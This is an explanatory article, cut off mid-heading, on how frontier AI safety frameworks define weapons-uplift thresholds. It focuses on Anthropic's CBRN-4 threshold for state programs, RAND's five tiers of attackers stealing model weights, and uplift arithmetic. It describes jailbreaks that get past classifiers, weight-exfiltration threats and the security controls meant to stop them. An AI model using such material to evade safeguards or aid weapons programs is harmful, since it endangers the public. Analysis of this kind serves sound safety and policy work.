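# State weapons programs and "moderately resourced" groups in AI capability thresholds

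## What capability thresholds are and why they name an actor

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. AI companies publish thresholds for a small number of dangers, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction, help with major cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control. The weapons thresholds nearly always concern a model's ability to help someone, and the companies describe who that is, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree or a team of experts with millions of dollars.

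### How a threshold triggers safeguards

These thresholds appear in documents called frontier safety frameworks, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the first ones in late 2023. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, more than a dozen companies now have a framework, and most adopted theirs after signing safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The frameworks began as voluntary, but governments in California, New York and the European Union have started to require something similar, according to Anthropic (2026).

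Companies reserve the frameworks for a narrow class of risk. According to the Forum, the model must add something that search engines and other existing tools do not, and the harm must be severe and widespread, have a credible path to occurring, and be sudden or hard to reverse. The standard example is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A framework is built around a conditional promise. The developer describes a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would require, tests its models as they improve, and adds the safeguards when a model reaches that threshold. The developer can still release the model if it judges that the new safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. The Forum argues that this arrangement keeps a company from paying for heavy protection years too early or starting to build it only after the danger has arrived.

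Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. The link between thresholds and safeguards has since loosened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.

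The safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards protect against misuse by people with ordinary access to the model, through an app or a paid API. Under ASL-3, separate programs called classifiers check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or structuring requests that get past the protections. Its main worry is the "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works repeatedly and so lets someone extract a long chain of instructions.

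Security safeguards protect against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's classifiers. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls under ASL-3. Some are ordinary good practice, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights of a large model are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, compared company policies and found that each one paired its thresholds with both weight security and deployment measures (METR, 2025).

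Judging the strength of either kind of safeguard requires some idea of who will attack it. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security controls mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It reasoned that the lower weapons threshold concerns large numbers of ordinary users with access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. For the upper threshold, it recommends that developers also be able to resist well-funded and well-staffed attackers. The description of the actor therefore determines how much help counts as dangerous and gives a first idea of how strong security has to be.

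### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do with an AI model, compared with what the same actor could do without it. Because it is a difference between two conditions, the model's answer alone is not enough to measure it.

Suppose a culture of brewer's yeast has stopped growing, and a model correctly answers that the growth medium has become too acidic. That answer might save three weeks for a student who has never run a culture, but the same answer saves no time for a specialist, who would have measured the acidity before asking the model. It also saves very little time for a student with a specialist in the next room, so an estimate of what an actor could do without the model has to include help from the people that actor can ask.

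A threshold that described only what a model knows would therefore leave out half of the comparison, because whether the model's help is "significant" depends on who receives it.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express the comparison as a ratio, U, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If the student completes one laboratory task in ten alone and five in ten with the model, U is 5. If the specialist completes nine in ten either way, U is 1, meaning the model added nothing. For a beginner who could do none of the tasks alone, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a separate warning sign, because the model has turned someone who posed no threat into a threat. They would also test the model by itself, since a person who merely relays its answers has contributed nothing.

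The ratio suits beginners much better than experts. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so an actor who succeeds at a rate H without the model can never show a ratio above 1/H. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning experiments around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. A team that succeeds more than one time in five without the model could not reach that ratio, however useful the model was. Help to such a team has to be measured in other ways, such as the months it saves, the specialists it no longer has to recruit, or a design it could not have produced without the model.

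Measuring what an actor could do "without the model" also requires choosing a date for the comparison. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, recorded that in May 2025 Anthropic measured its lower threshold against the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI measured against the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta compared their models with whatever else was currently available. A moving baseline is closer to the real choice an attacker faces today, but each new model may add only a little to the one before, so that no single release crosses the threshold even though the total increase is large. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed year avoids that problem but becomes more artificial as time passes.

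Organizations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organization RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, whether the purpose is good or bad; the UK's AI safety institute has used it only for help to people with harmful aims; and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model version over another. Anthropic used it for weapons risks without defining how to measure it. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) has since described uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it. That description covers harm that has already happened, while the thresholds concern harm that might happen.

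### Money, staff and facilities

Access to a laboratory may separate two students as much as expertise separates a student from a specialist. To account for such differences, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes that experimenters first write a short story describing who the actor is, what they want and what resources they have. For a lone, unskilled person with little money, uplift might mean completing a procedure with poor materials and no new equipment, but testing a government laboratory this way would be pointless.

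The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, also treats risk as depending on the actor's motives, resources and constraints as well as on the model. Causing mass harm usually takes several tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The others may require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or legally controlled materials. The Institute adds that some actors may already have tools that serve them better than a general AI model would.

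An actor's means depend mostly on money, skilled staff and facilities. Money buys equipment, materials, time and other people's services. Skilled staff bring expertise, including tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to pass on in writing. Facilities are the laboratories, workshops and test sites where the work happens. A language model can substitute most directly for staff expertise, though how much tacit knowledge it can replace is disputed. The Forum cautions that information alone may not remove the need for a laboratory.

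An example with invented figures shows how the attributes interact. Suppose a project needs both expertise and a suitable laboratory, the two are independent, and a model raises an actor's chance of having the expertise from 10% to 50%. If the actor has a 1% chance of getting a laboratory, its chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it already has a laboratory, its chance of success rises from 10% to 50%. Both increases are fivefold, but the second is a hundred times larger in percentage points. By this arithmetic, the most worrying individual actor is one that lacks only expertise. Actors without a laboratory may still matter more in total if there are enough of them.

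### Two tiers of actor

Most developers deal with this variety by sorting actors into two rough tiers. The lower tier is a person or small group with a basic technical background, and the upper tier is an actor that already has experts. In May 2025 the Forum found that all its member companies had some version of a lower-tier threshold, for a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Several also had an upper-tier threshold, but they did not agree on what it should be.

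Thresholds for beginners usually cover known agents, which more people would be able to make with a model's help, while those for experts usually cover new agents worse than the experts could have made before. In Microsoft's framework, the level depends partly on the user's expertise and the novelty of the threat. The level is "High" if a model gives a meaningful gain to someone with a general science education on a known threat, or to a PhD-level expert on a novel one. If it gives the expert only some assistance with a known threat, the level is "Medium".

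Anthropic's pair of thresholds is the one that has explicitly mentioned states. In 2025 the lower threshold, CBRN-3, concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, and the upper, CBRN-4, concerned "moderately resourced state programs" with their own expert teams. A state weapons program, in this sense, is a government-run effort to develop weapons, with its own staff, budget and facilities. Since 2026 the company has used the label CB-1 for its threshold on known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for its threshold on novel ones. The actor in the upper threshold is now a "well-resourced team", which need not belong to a state.

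Money separates the tiers less than one might expect. When Anthropic assessed CBRN-3, it assumed attackers who had funding and up to a year, and who lacked only specialized expertise at the start. The upper-tier actor also has trained people and, if it is a state program, presumably facilities for them to work in. Funding, trained people and facilities had no figures attached to them in 2025, and Anthropic's wording still does not address facilities. The amount of help is defined just as loosely. The Forum noted that companies describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and leave the meaning to judgment.

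This vagueness matters more now than when the companies wrote the thresholds, because learning that a new model meets the lower tier is no longer very informative. MCNAIR pointed out in a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The open question for each new model is how much it adds to what experts can already do, and experiments on beginners are weak evidence about that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes the difference between novices and expert practitioners among the reasons a result may not carry over from one group to another. Imitating a well-equipped program is harder still because, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute observed, a developer may be unable to reproduce the time, infrastructure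 and niche expertise that a malicious actor has.

How much money, how many trained people and what sort of laboratory must an actor have to fit a description such as "moderately resourced"? How can a developer measure what a model adds to a program that already has all of these? And why have developers put states in the upper tier, when states seem to need the help least?

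## Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold of March 2025

Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025. CBRN-4 was above the existing CBRN-3 threshold, which concerned people with basic technical backgrounds. It remained in force until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic had the idea of an upper tier before it mentioned states. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, included an early guess at what its fourth safety level, ASL-4, would cover. At that level, AI might have become the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons, or releasing a model without safeguards might be able to cause millions of deaths. These descriptions concern the size of the danger, whoever is behind it, whereas in 2025 Anthropic described who would receive the help.

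Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with ASL-3 safeguards only after a further assessment had shown that the model did not need stronger ones. For weapons, this meant showing that the model had not reached the CBRN-4 threshold. The company therefore had to judge whether each such model would substantially help a kind of state program that it had described in two sentences.

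### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as the ability to "substantially uplift" the CBRN development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Its three examples of such help were novel weapons design, the acceleration of existing processes, and a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers".

Anthropic gave no figure for "substantially" and repeated the word in its example about speed, so the example does little to clarify how large the difference must be. For CBRN-3 it wrote "significantly", also without a figure. In a footnote to CBRN-3, Anthropic added that it keeps a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that concern it, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. CBRN-4 has no such footnote, and outsiders cannot tell whether the list covers help to state programs.

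To meet the threshold, a model has to increase a state program's "development capabilities", which can grow years before the program has a weapon. The CBRN-3 threshold refers to creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so Anthropic's concern there was a finished weapon. Read literally, the CBRN-4 wording excludes help with using a weapon the program already has, although Anthropic probably did not intend that.

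Anthropic did not define "moderately resourced" or name a country that fits the description. "Moderately" could set a minimum, which would include the richest programs, or it could mean the middle of the range, below the programs of the great powers. The second reading fits the rest of the threshold better, since a program at the top already has most of what a model could offer. Even on that reading, the threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which need very different facilities and budgets, so a moderate budget for one may be far too small for another.

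Anthropic did explain almost the same words elsewhere in the document, for a different purpose. Its tests had to allow for "post-training enhancements", or ways of making a finished model more capable, such as extra training on specialized data or software that lets the model use tools. The company considered only "widely accessible" enhancements, which it defined in a footnote as techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", meaning that they do not require large amounts of custom infrastructure or any confidential information. Anthropic had in mind people who might steal a model, or use the company's customization service, and then improve the model.

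That explanation cannot apply to CBRN-4, because a government weapons program has confidential information almost by definition and may well have custom infrastructure too. A state program that obtained a model could also improve it by methods unavailable to the group in the footnote, so a test that allowed only for widely accessible enhancements might understate the help the program would get. Anthropic partly addressed this by requiring its testers to consider the resources of a "realistic attacker", which for CBRN-4 ought to mean a state.

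The parenthetical "with relevant expert teams" is the most definite detail about the program. It means the program already has specialists in the right fields, so the model has to add something to an existing team. The number and skill of those experts are not specified.

The three examples describe different kinds of help. As an analogy, suppose a mid-sized country has a space program with competent engineers. A model could give them an engine design they would not have found themselves. It could cut the time they need to finish an engine they were already building from eight years to five. Or it could help them solve a problem they had been stuck on, such as a part that kept cracking under heat. Anthropic introduced its examples with "such as" and joined them with "or", so any one of them would be enough, and some other kind of help might be too.

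Each case requires different evidence. Outside experts can examine a design, though they still have to decide whether the program could have produced it alone. To measure acceleration, a developer needs to know how long the program's work normally takes. To recognize a lower barrier, it needs to know where the program is stuck, which a state is unlikely to publish. This last example also fits poorly with a program that has relevant experts, because the barriers a language model most easily removes are gaps in knowledge, and such a program has fewer of those.

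### The working definition

In Appendix C of the policy, which set out the thresholds in more detail, Anthropic repeated the sentence and added that it "currently" defined CBRN-4 as uplift that would let a team with "skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" approximate the capabilities of a "world-class, state-backed bioweapons team".

The threshold's main clause covers help given to a state program, while the working definition covers help given to early-career biologists, who might work for a government, a company or nobody. A state-backed team is there the standard the biologists have to reach.

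Some cases would meet one description but not the other. A model that raised a private group of young biologists to the level of the best government teams would meet the working definition with no state program involved. A model that helped senior scientists in an established program halve its development time would meet the clause, but those scientists are not entry-level and might still fall short of world class. Help to a nuclear or chemical program fits only the clause, because the working definition concerns biology.

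The amount of help differs as well. Cutting a third off a program's timetable could reasonably count as substantial acceleration. Moving a team from the skills of new PhDs to those of a world-class weapons program is a much larger change, which normally takes many years of work alongside experienced people. A model could therefore be very useful to a state program and still fall well short of the working definition.

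The two sentences would be consistent if Anthropic pictured a moderately resourced state program as one whose experts are competent but unexceptional, roughly at the level of new PhDs, and the strongest states as having world-class teams. CBRN-4 would then describe a model that raises a moderately resourced program to the level of the strongest states. But "moderately resourced" would then refer only to the skill of the staff, not to the program's money or facilities. Anthropic did not explain how the two sentences relate.

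The word "capabilities" raises a similar problem. It could mean only what a world-class team knows and can design, or it could also include the laboratories, supplies and protected sites that a state provides. A good enough language model might bring a group of biologists close to the team's expertise, but it could never give them a state's facilities. Anthropic presumably meant expertise, since otherwise no model could cross the threshold.

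The working definition is more practical because a company can recruit people with new biology PhDs for an experiment but cannot recruit a state weapons program. The comparison at the other end still cannot be tested, since no company can watch a world-class bioweapons team at work and score it. In one test of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic relied on an outside specialist to judge whether the model would meaningfully help experts develop novel biological threats. That question matches neither sentence exactly, because it concerns experts in general, without a state program or world-class team for comparison, and covers only novel threats.

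If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's rule was to follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and to try to clarify the text in the next update. That update, version 2.2, came six weeks later and changed neither sentence.

### What CBRN-3 fixed and CBRN-4 left open

CBRN-3 is also loosely worded, but Anthropic stated that it would assess that threshold against the online resources of 2023, assuming attackers with funding and up to a year of time. The definition of CBRN-4 includes no such comparison.

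| | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Individuals or groups with basic science or engineering backgrounds | Clause: moderately resourced state programs with expert teams. Working definition: a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Clause: the same four. Working definition: biological only |
| What counts as enough help | Significant assistance in obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Clause: substantial uplift to development. Working definition: rough equality with a world-class, state-backed team |
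| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | None |
| Funding | Assumed, with no amount | "Moderately resourced" in the clause; nothing in the working definition |
| Time | Up to one year | None |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 | ASL-4 expected, with no description |

Whether a model makes the difference between a program's success and failure can depend on the time limit, which Anthropic did not specify. Suppose a program would need six years to reach a goal without the model and four years with it. It would fail either way in three years and succeed either way in ten, but in five years it would succeed only with the model. Counting the two years saved avoids this problem, but the evaluator then has to know that the program would have needed six years, and only people inside it are likely to have a good estimate.

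The missing baseline in CBRN-4 is as much of a problem. In a footnote to CBRN-3, Anthropic acknowledged that its comparison with the online resources of 2023 is "hard to make in practice" and said it chose that year because it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of AI models were creating relative to the world in 2023. It described this as the aim of the whole policy, so a reader could fairly apply the same year to CBRN-4. But online resources would still be the wrong comparison for a state program, which in 2023 had its own specialists and perhaps decades of unpublished records. A developer would have to guess at their quality before it could estimate what a model adds.

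These omissions can make the threshold easier or harder to cross, depending on what the evaluator assumes. An evaluator who imagines a weak program, a long period and no other AI tools will find a large effect, while one who imagines a strong program with good tools of its own will find very little. Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards when in doubt, but that rule favors caution only if the people applying it have first decided which program they mean.

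### The missing safeguards

Anthropic did not describe the safeguards that CBRN-4 was meant to trigger. It had written several pages of requirements for CBRN-3, but for CBRN-4 it wrote that it expected to need the "ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards" and planned to explain them in a future update. Under a separate threshold for AI research, it noted that the ASL-4 Security Standard would protect model weights against theft by state-level adversaries. This was a large step up from the ASL-3 standard, which did not cover hackers from state programs that specifically target Anthropic, but the company listed no controls for achieving it.

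In 2023 Anthropic had written more about ASL-4, while warning that it was too early to define the level with confidence. It outlined security that would make stealing a model prohibitively costly, even for a state helped by many Anthropic employees and the model itself. The company mentioned the secure rooms that US intelligence agencies use for classified material, and it expected the work to need new research and several years of planning. It also promised that before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the capabilities that called for ASL-4 and tests to give early warning of them.

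Anthropic dropped that promise in the same update that introduced CBRN-4. It said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that defining each level before reaching the previous one would therefore add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change is listed in the changelog at the end of the policy. In its website summary of the update, Anthropic mentioned the new threshold and the new promise, but not the dropped promise.

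The omission drew criticism when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete on the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 and had not done so. He asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. The spokesperson also said the company could not change the policy at will, since its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. After publication, Anthropic told Obsolete that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but replied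 that the 2023 promise had also covered the early-warning tests.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, called the same charge false in an online forum, where he posts in a personal capacity. He wrote that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, such as CBRN-4 and the AI research threshold AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release.

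Much of this disagreement comes from the term ASL-4, which people used for both a level of ability and the safeguards that go with it. Hubinger was right that the policy defined the ability, though the definition was hard to apply, and Lovely was right that it gave no usable account of the safeguards. AI R&D-4 was a confusing example because Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for it, despite its number. In October 2024, the company had decided to stop fixing its tests in advance and to argue the case for each model separately, saying that its best tests changed too often.

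The omission did not violate the policy as it stood in May 2025. Anthropic had committed to describing the safeguards for a threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. It judged that no model had reached CBRN-4. But this left outsiders unable to see whether the company was preparing for that level, or what burdens it would take on if it concluded that a model had reached it.

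The cost matters because Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the 2026 rewrite, that the company came to see this as a flaw in its old policy. Crossing a higher threshold would have brought very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed. That incentive can affect the decision more when the threshold depends on judgment, as CBRN-4 did, than when it depends on a number.

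Anthropic never published the description it had planned. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, note that version 3.0 of the policy removed the ASL-4 standards on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid". It prefers to set out what a developer should have to argue about the risk from its systems and which actors that argument must cover.

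## RAND's scale of attackers and the case for placing states higher

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attempts to steal an AI model into five categories, and the top two describe operations that governments run. The report gives state hackers a headcount, a budget and a deadline. Anthropic's "moderately resourced" state program, which came a year later, never had any of these. Anthropic listed the report among the guidance for its ASL-3 security standard, which excluded most state attackers. Its reason for excluding them is also the main argument for putting states in the upper tier of weapons thresholds.

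### Five categories of attack

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior employees of leading AI companies. With the experts' help, they scored 38 attack methods, from phishing to an armed break-in, by how likely an attacker in each category was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight methods looked infeasible for the three lower categories but feasible for at least one of the upper two.

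RAND calls the categories "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a company would need to stop attacks of that kind.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker already has | Answering level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
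| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
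| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept the same figures when they applied the scale to the theft of research methods.

The categories describe operations, so one state can appear in several of them. According to RAND, the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Less wealthy states can also reach the upper part of the scale. RAND cites reports that North Korea spends roughly $400 million to $800 million on hacking, enough for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 budget ceiling but less than one at the OC5 ceiling.

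The budgets also understate what a state brings to an attack. They cover one operation, and RAND points out that a state's marginal cost per attack is far below the full cost of developing the capability, because the state reuses its tools. The OC4 figures allow $100,000 per person for a year, little more than a salary in many countries, so the operation must depend on equipment and access that the state has already paid for.

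None of these numbers carry over directly to weapons. A hacking operation can use a state's existing infrastructure, while a new weapons program may have to build laboratories and production sites. A country with excellent hackers may have a weak weapons program, or none. But RAND at least specified the number of people, their experience, the time, the money and the existing infrastructure. For CBRN-4, Anthropic specified a skill level, that of entry-level PhD biologists, but gave no figures for the rest.

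One person with $10,000 and a capable AI agent may now belong in a higher category on RAND's scale than in 2024. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The categories themselves still work because RAND defined them by comparison, such as "comparable to ten individuals".

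The higher security levels are much harder to reach. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL4, a company isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and vets its investors. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a completely separate network, except where it needs them to run a product. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A later essay by researchers who worked on the report, published by the US think tank IFP, called for a national effort to reach SL5.

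The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The figures for states are therefore the least certain part of the scale. Many state attacks never become public, so the known cases probably understate the threat from states.

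### Whom ASL-3 security left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed the attackers that ASL-3 security had to resist: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Except for the state programs, the list is close to RAND's OC3.

Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target the company, for example through a new combination of attack methods or by compromising an employee. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can exploit "zero-days", software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about.

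Anthropic's reason was that the follow-up assessment "should confirm" that the model would not "meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The assessment had to show that the model was far enough from CBRN-4. Anthropic was therefore predicting that a state would have little use for stolen weights. If the assessment had not supported that prediction, ASL-3 would not have been enough.

The test does not quite match the reason. CBRN-4 required "substantial" uplift to weapons development, so a model could fall below that threshold and still help a state meaningfully. The word "harm" also covers more than weapons. A state might want the weights for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold in 2025, only a promise to keep assessing the risk. Ruling out CBRN-4 therefore did not show that a state hacking agency would gain nothing from the model.

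The reason fits the ten non-state groups even less well. Anthropic chose them for their resources and hacking skill, which are weak evidence of whether they employ biologists or chemists. A criminal group could be expert at breaking into networks and know no more about weapons than the people described in CBRN-3, in which case a stolen model might help it a great deal. Anthropic did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot tell how many fit this description.

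Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks matter more than theft at this tier. That argument is strongest when a thief keeps the weights, because the theft then adds only a few users. But a state could share the weights or lose control of them, and anyone could then run the model without safeguards. There is some precedent for this, since RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly.

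ASL-3 security was narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the matching number. RAND includes insiders in OC3, such as a senior member of the research team. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic excluded from the attackers ASL-3 covered any employee who had access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access, reasoning that they were too few to affect the risk much. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

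### Why states sit in the upper tier

The tiers are in this order mainly because a program with experts needs a more capable model to benefit. A model that explains standard laboratory methods can fill many of the gaps in a science graduate's knowledge. A professional team already knows those methods, so a model helps only if it matches or exceeds the team in some part of its work. If models improve steadily across the board, they will become useful to graduates first, to specialists later and to the best-staffed programs last.

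The kind of weapon involved is another reason to place states higher. Several companies' frameworks put novel weapons in the upper tier, and designing a new weapon is harder for a model than explaining a known one. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, wrote in October 2024 that AI had increased the possibility of enhanced or novel biological agents, but that the bar was still very high and few organizations could create one. It pointed to obstacles that a chat model does not remove, such as the quality of the biological data and the slow work of linking a genetic sequence to its effects.

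A second reason is that there are many novices, meaning people with some technical training but no specialist skill. When Anthropic explained why CBRN-3 called for ASL-3 safeguards, it said that a model at that threshold could "greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this sort of damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve as much. There are few state programs, and helping an existing one does not add to their number. A model could increase that number, though, if it made a program feasible for a state that had previously considered one too difficult.

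States can also steal weights, and classifiers do not protect a stolen copy, so safeguards against states are much more expensive. Protecting the weights from a determined state would require SL4 or SL5. If Anthropic had put states in the lower tier, it would have had to reach that level of security before releasing any model that significantly helped science graduates. Anthropic has since described its ASL-3 deployment safeguards as mainly concerned with actors of "relatively modest resources and expertise".

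The difference in cost persisted after Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The new version's recommendations to the industry include RAND SL4, which the blogger thezvi noted with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's own unconditional commitment for chemical and biological thresholds is to maintain at least ASL-3 protections.

Cost is a weaker justification than the other two. It gives a company a reason to postpone the obligation, but it has no bearing on whether states are less dangerous. The argument from theft can even count against placing states higher, because a developer that cannot keep its weights from a state should want to know about even small amounts of help the model would give that state.

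### Ability to help and added risk

The argument about expertise concerns how capable a model must be before it helps a particular actor, while the argument about numbers concerns how much risk the model adds by helping that actor. These questions are easy to confuse, but an actor that is hard to help may still account for most of the added risk once a model can help it.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the answers can differ. Expected added deaths per year equal the number of actors, times the yearly chance that each attempts an attack, times the increase in an attack's chance of success, times the deaths from a successful attack.

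| | Novices | State programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000 people | 5 programs |
| Chance that each attempts an attack in a year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 40% |
| Deaths from one success | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year without the model | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year with the model | 100 | 2,000 |
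| **Added expected deaths per year** | **90** | **1,000** |

The model multiplies the novices' chance of success by ten and only doubles the states'. But its help to the states adds about eleven times as many expected deaths, because each state attack would kill far more people.

This ranking depends heavily on how likely a state is to use its weapon. If each program's yearly chance of use is 0.005% instead of 0.1%, the added deaths from states fall to 50, fewer than the 90 from novices. The added deaths from the two groups are equal at 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000.

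Experience cannot show which of those figures is right, because a few decades without an attack are compatible with either. At 0.1%, five programs would together use a weapon about once in 200 years, and at 0.005% about once in 4,000 years. The novice figures would be easier to check, since in this example the model raises novices' successes from about one in a hundred years to one in ten. An argument that states matter more, or less, than novices therefore depends on a judgment about governments' intentions, and testing a model cannot improve that judgment.

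Small effects on a state can also matter. With the original 0.1% chance of use, a model that raised the states' chance of success from 20% to 21.8% would add 90 expected deaths a year, as many as the tenfold improvement for novices. No realistic experiment could detect a change of 1.8 percentage points in a secret program. A threshold that requires "substantial" uplift would not cover it, even though the expected harm is the same.

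More realistic estimates can move the result a long way in the other direction. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used historical cases, expert judgment and forecasting to estimate the risk from lone attackers. It considered an AI system that raised the share of people with bachelor's degrees in science and technical subjects who could synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that enabled them to design worrying attack plans. In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

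Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 1,000 per successful attack by a novice in the invented example. GovAI's scenario has roughly a tenth as many additional successes but many more added deaths, because an epidemic can spread far beyond the original attack. The five state programs in the example would add 12,000 deaths a year if each had a 1.2% yearly chance of using its weapon. So the ranking also depends on whether novices could cause an epidemic or only a local attack.

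The calculation leaves out other ways a state program could cause harm. The weapon might escape by accident, or the state might pass it to someone else or use the threat of an attack to coerce its neighbors. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't affect the chance that the weapon is used, although a government might be more willing to use a weapon it trusted, or might build one mainly to deter others.

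Neither calculation shows where a capability threshold should go, because the example assumes that the same model helps both groups. A weaker model might help the novices but not the states, and it would then add no deaths from state programs, however dangerous those programs were. Putting states in the upper tier is therefore reasonable as an estimate of when a model starts to help them, but not as a ranking of how much they matter. The size of the danger affects how much protection the developer needs once a model can help states, and how confident it should be that its models cannot do so yet.

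### Whether skilled people gain first

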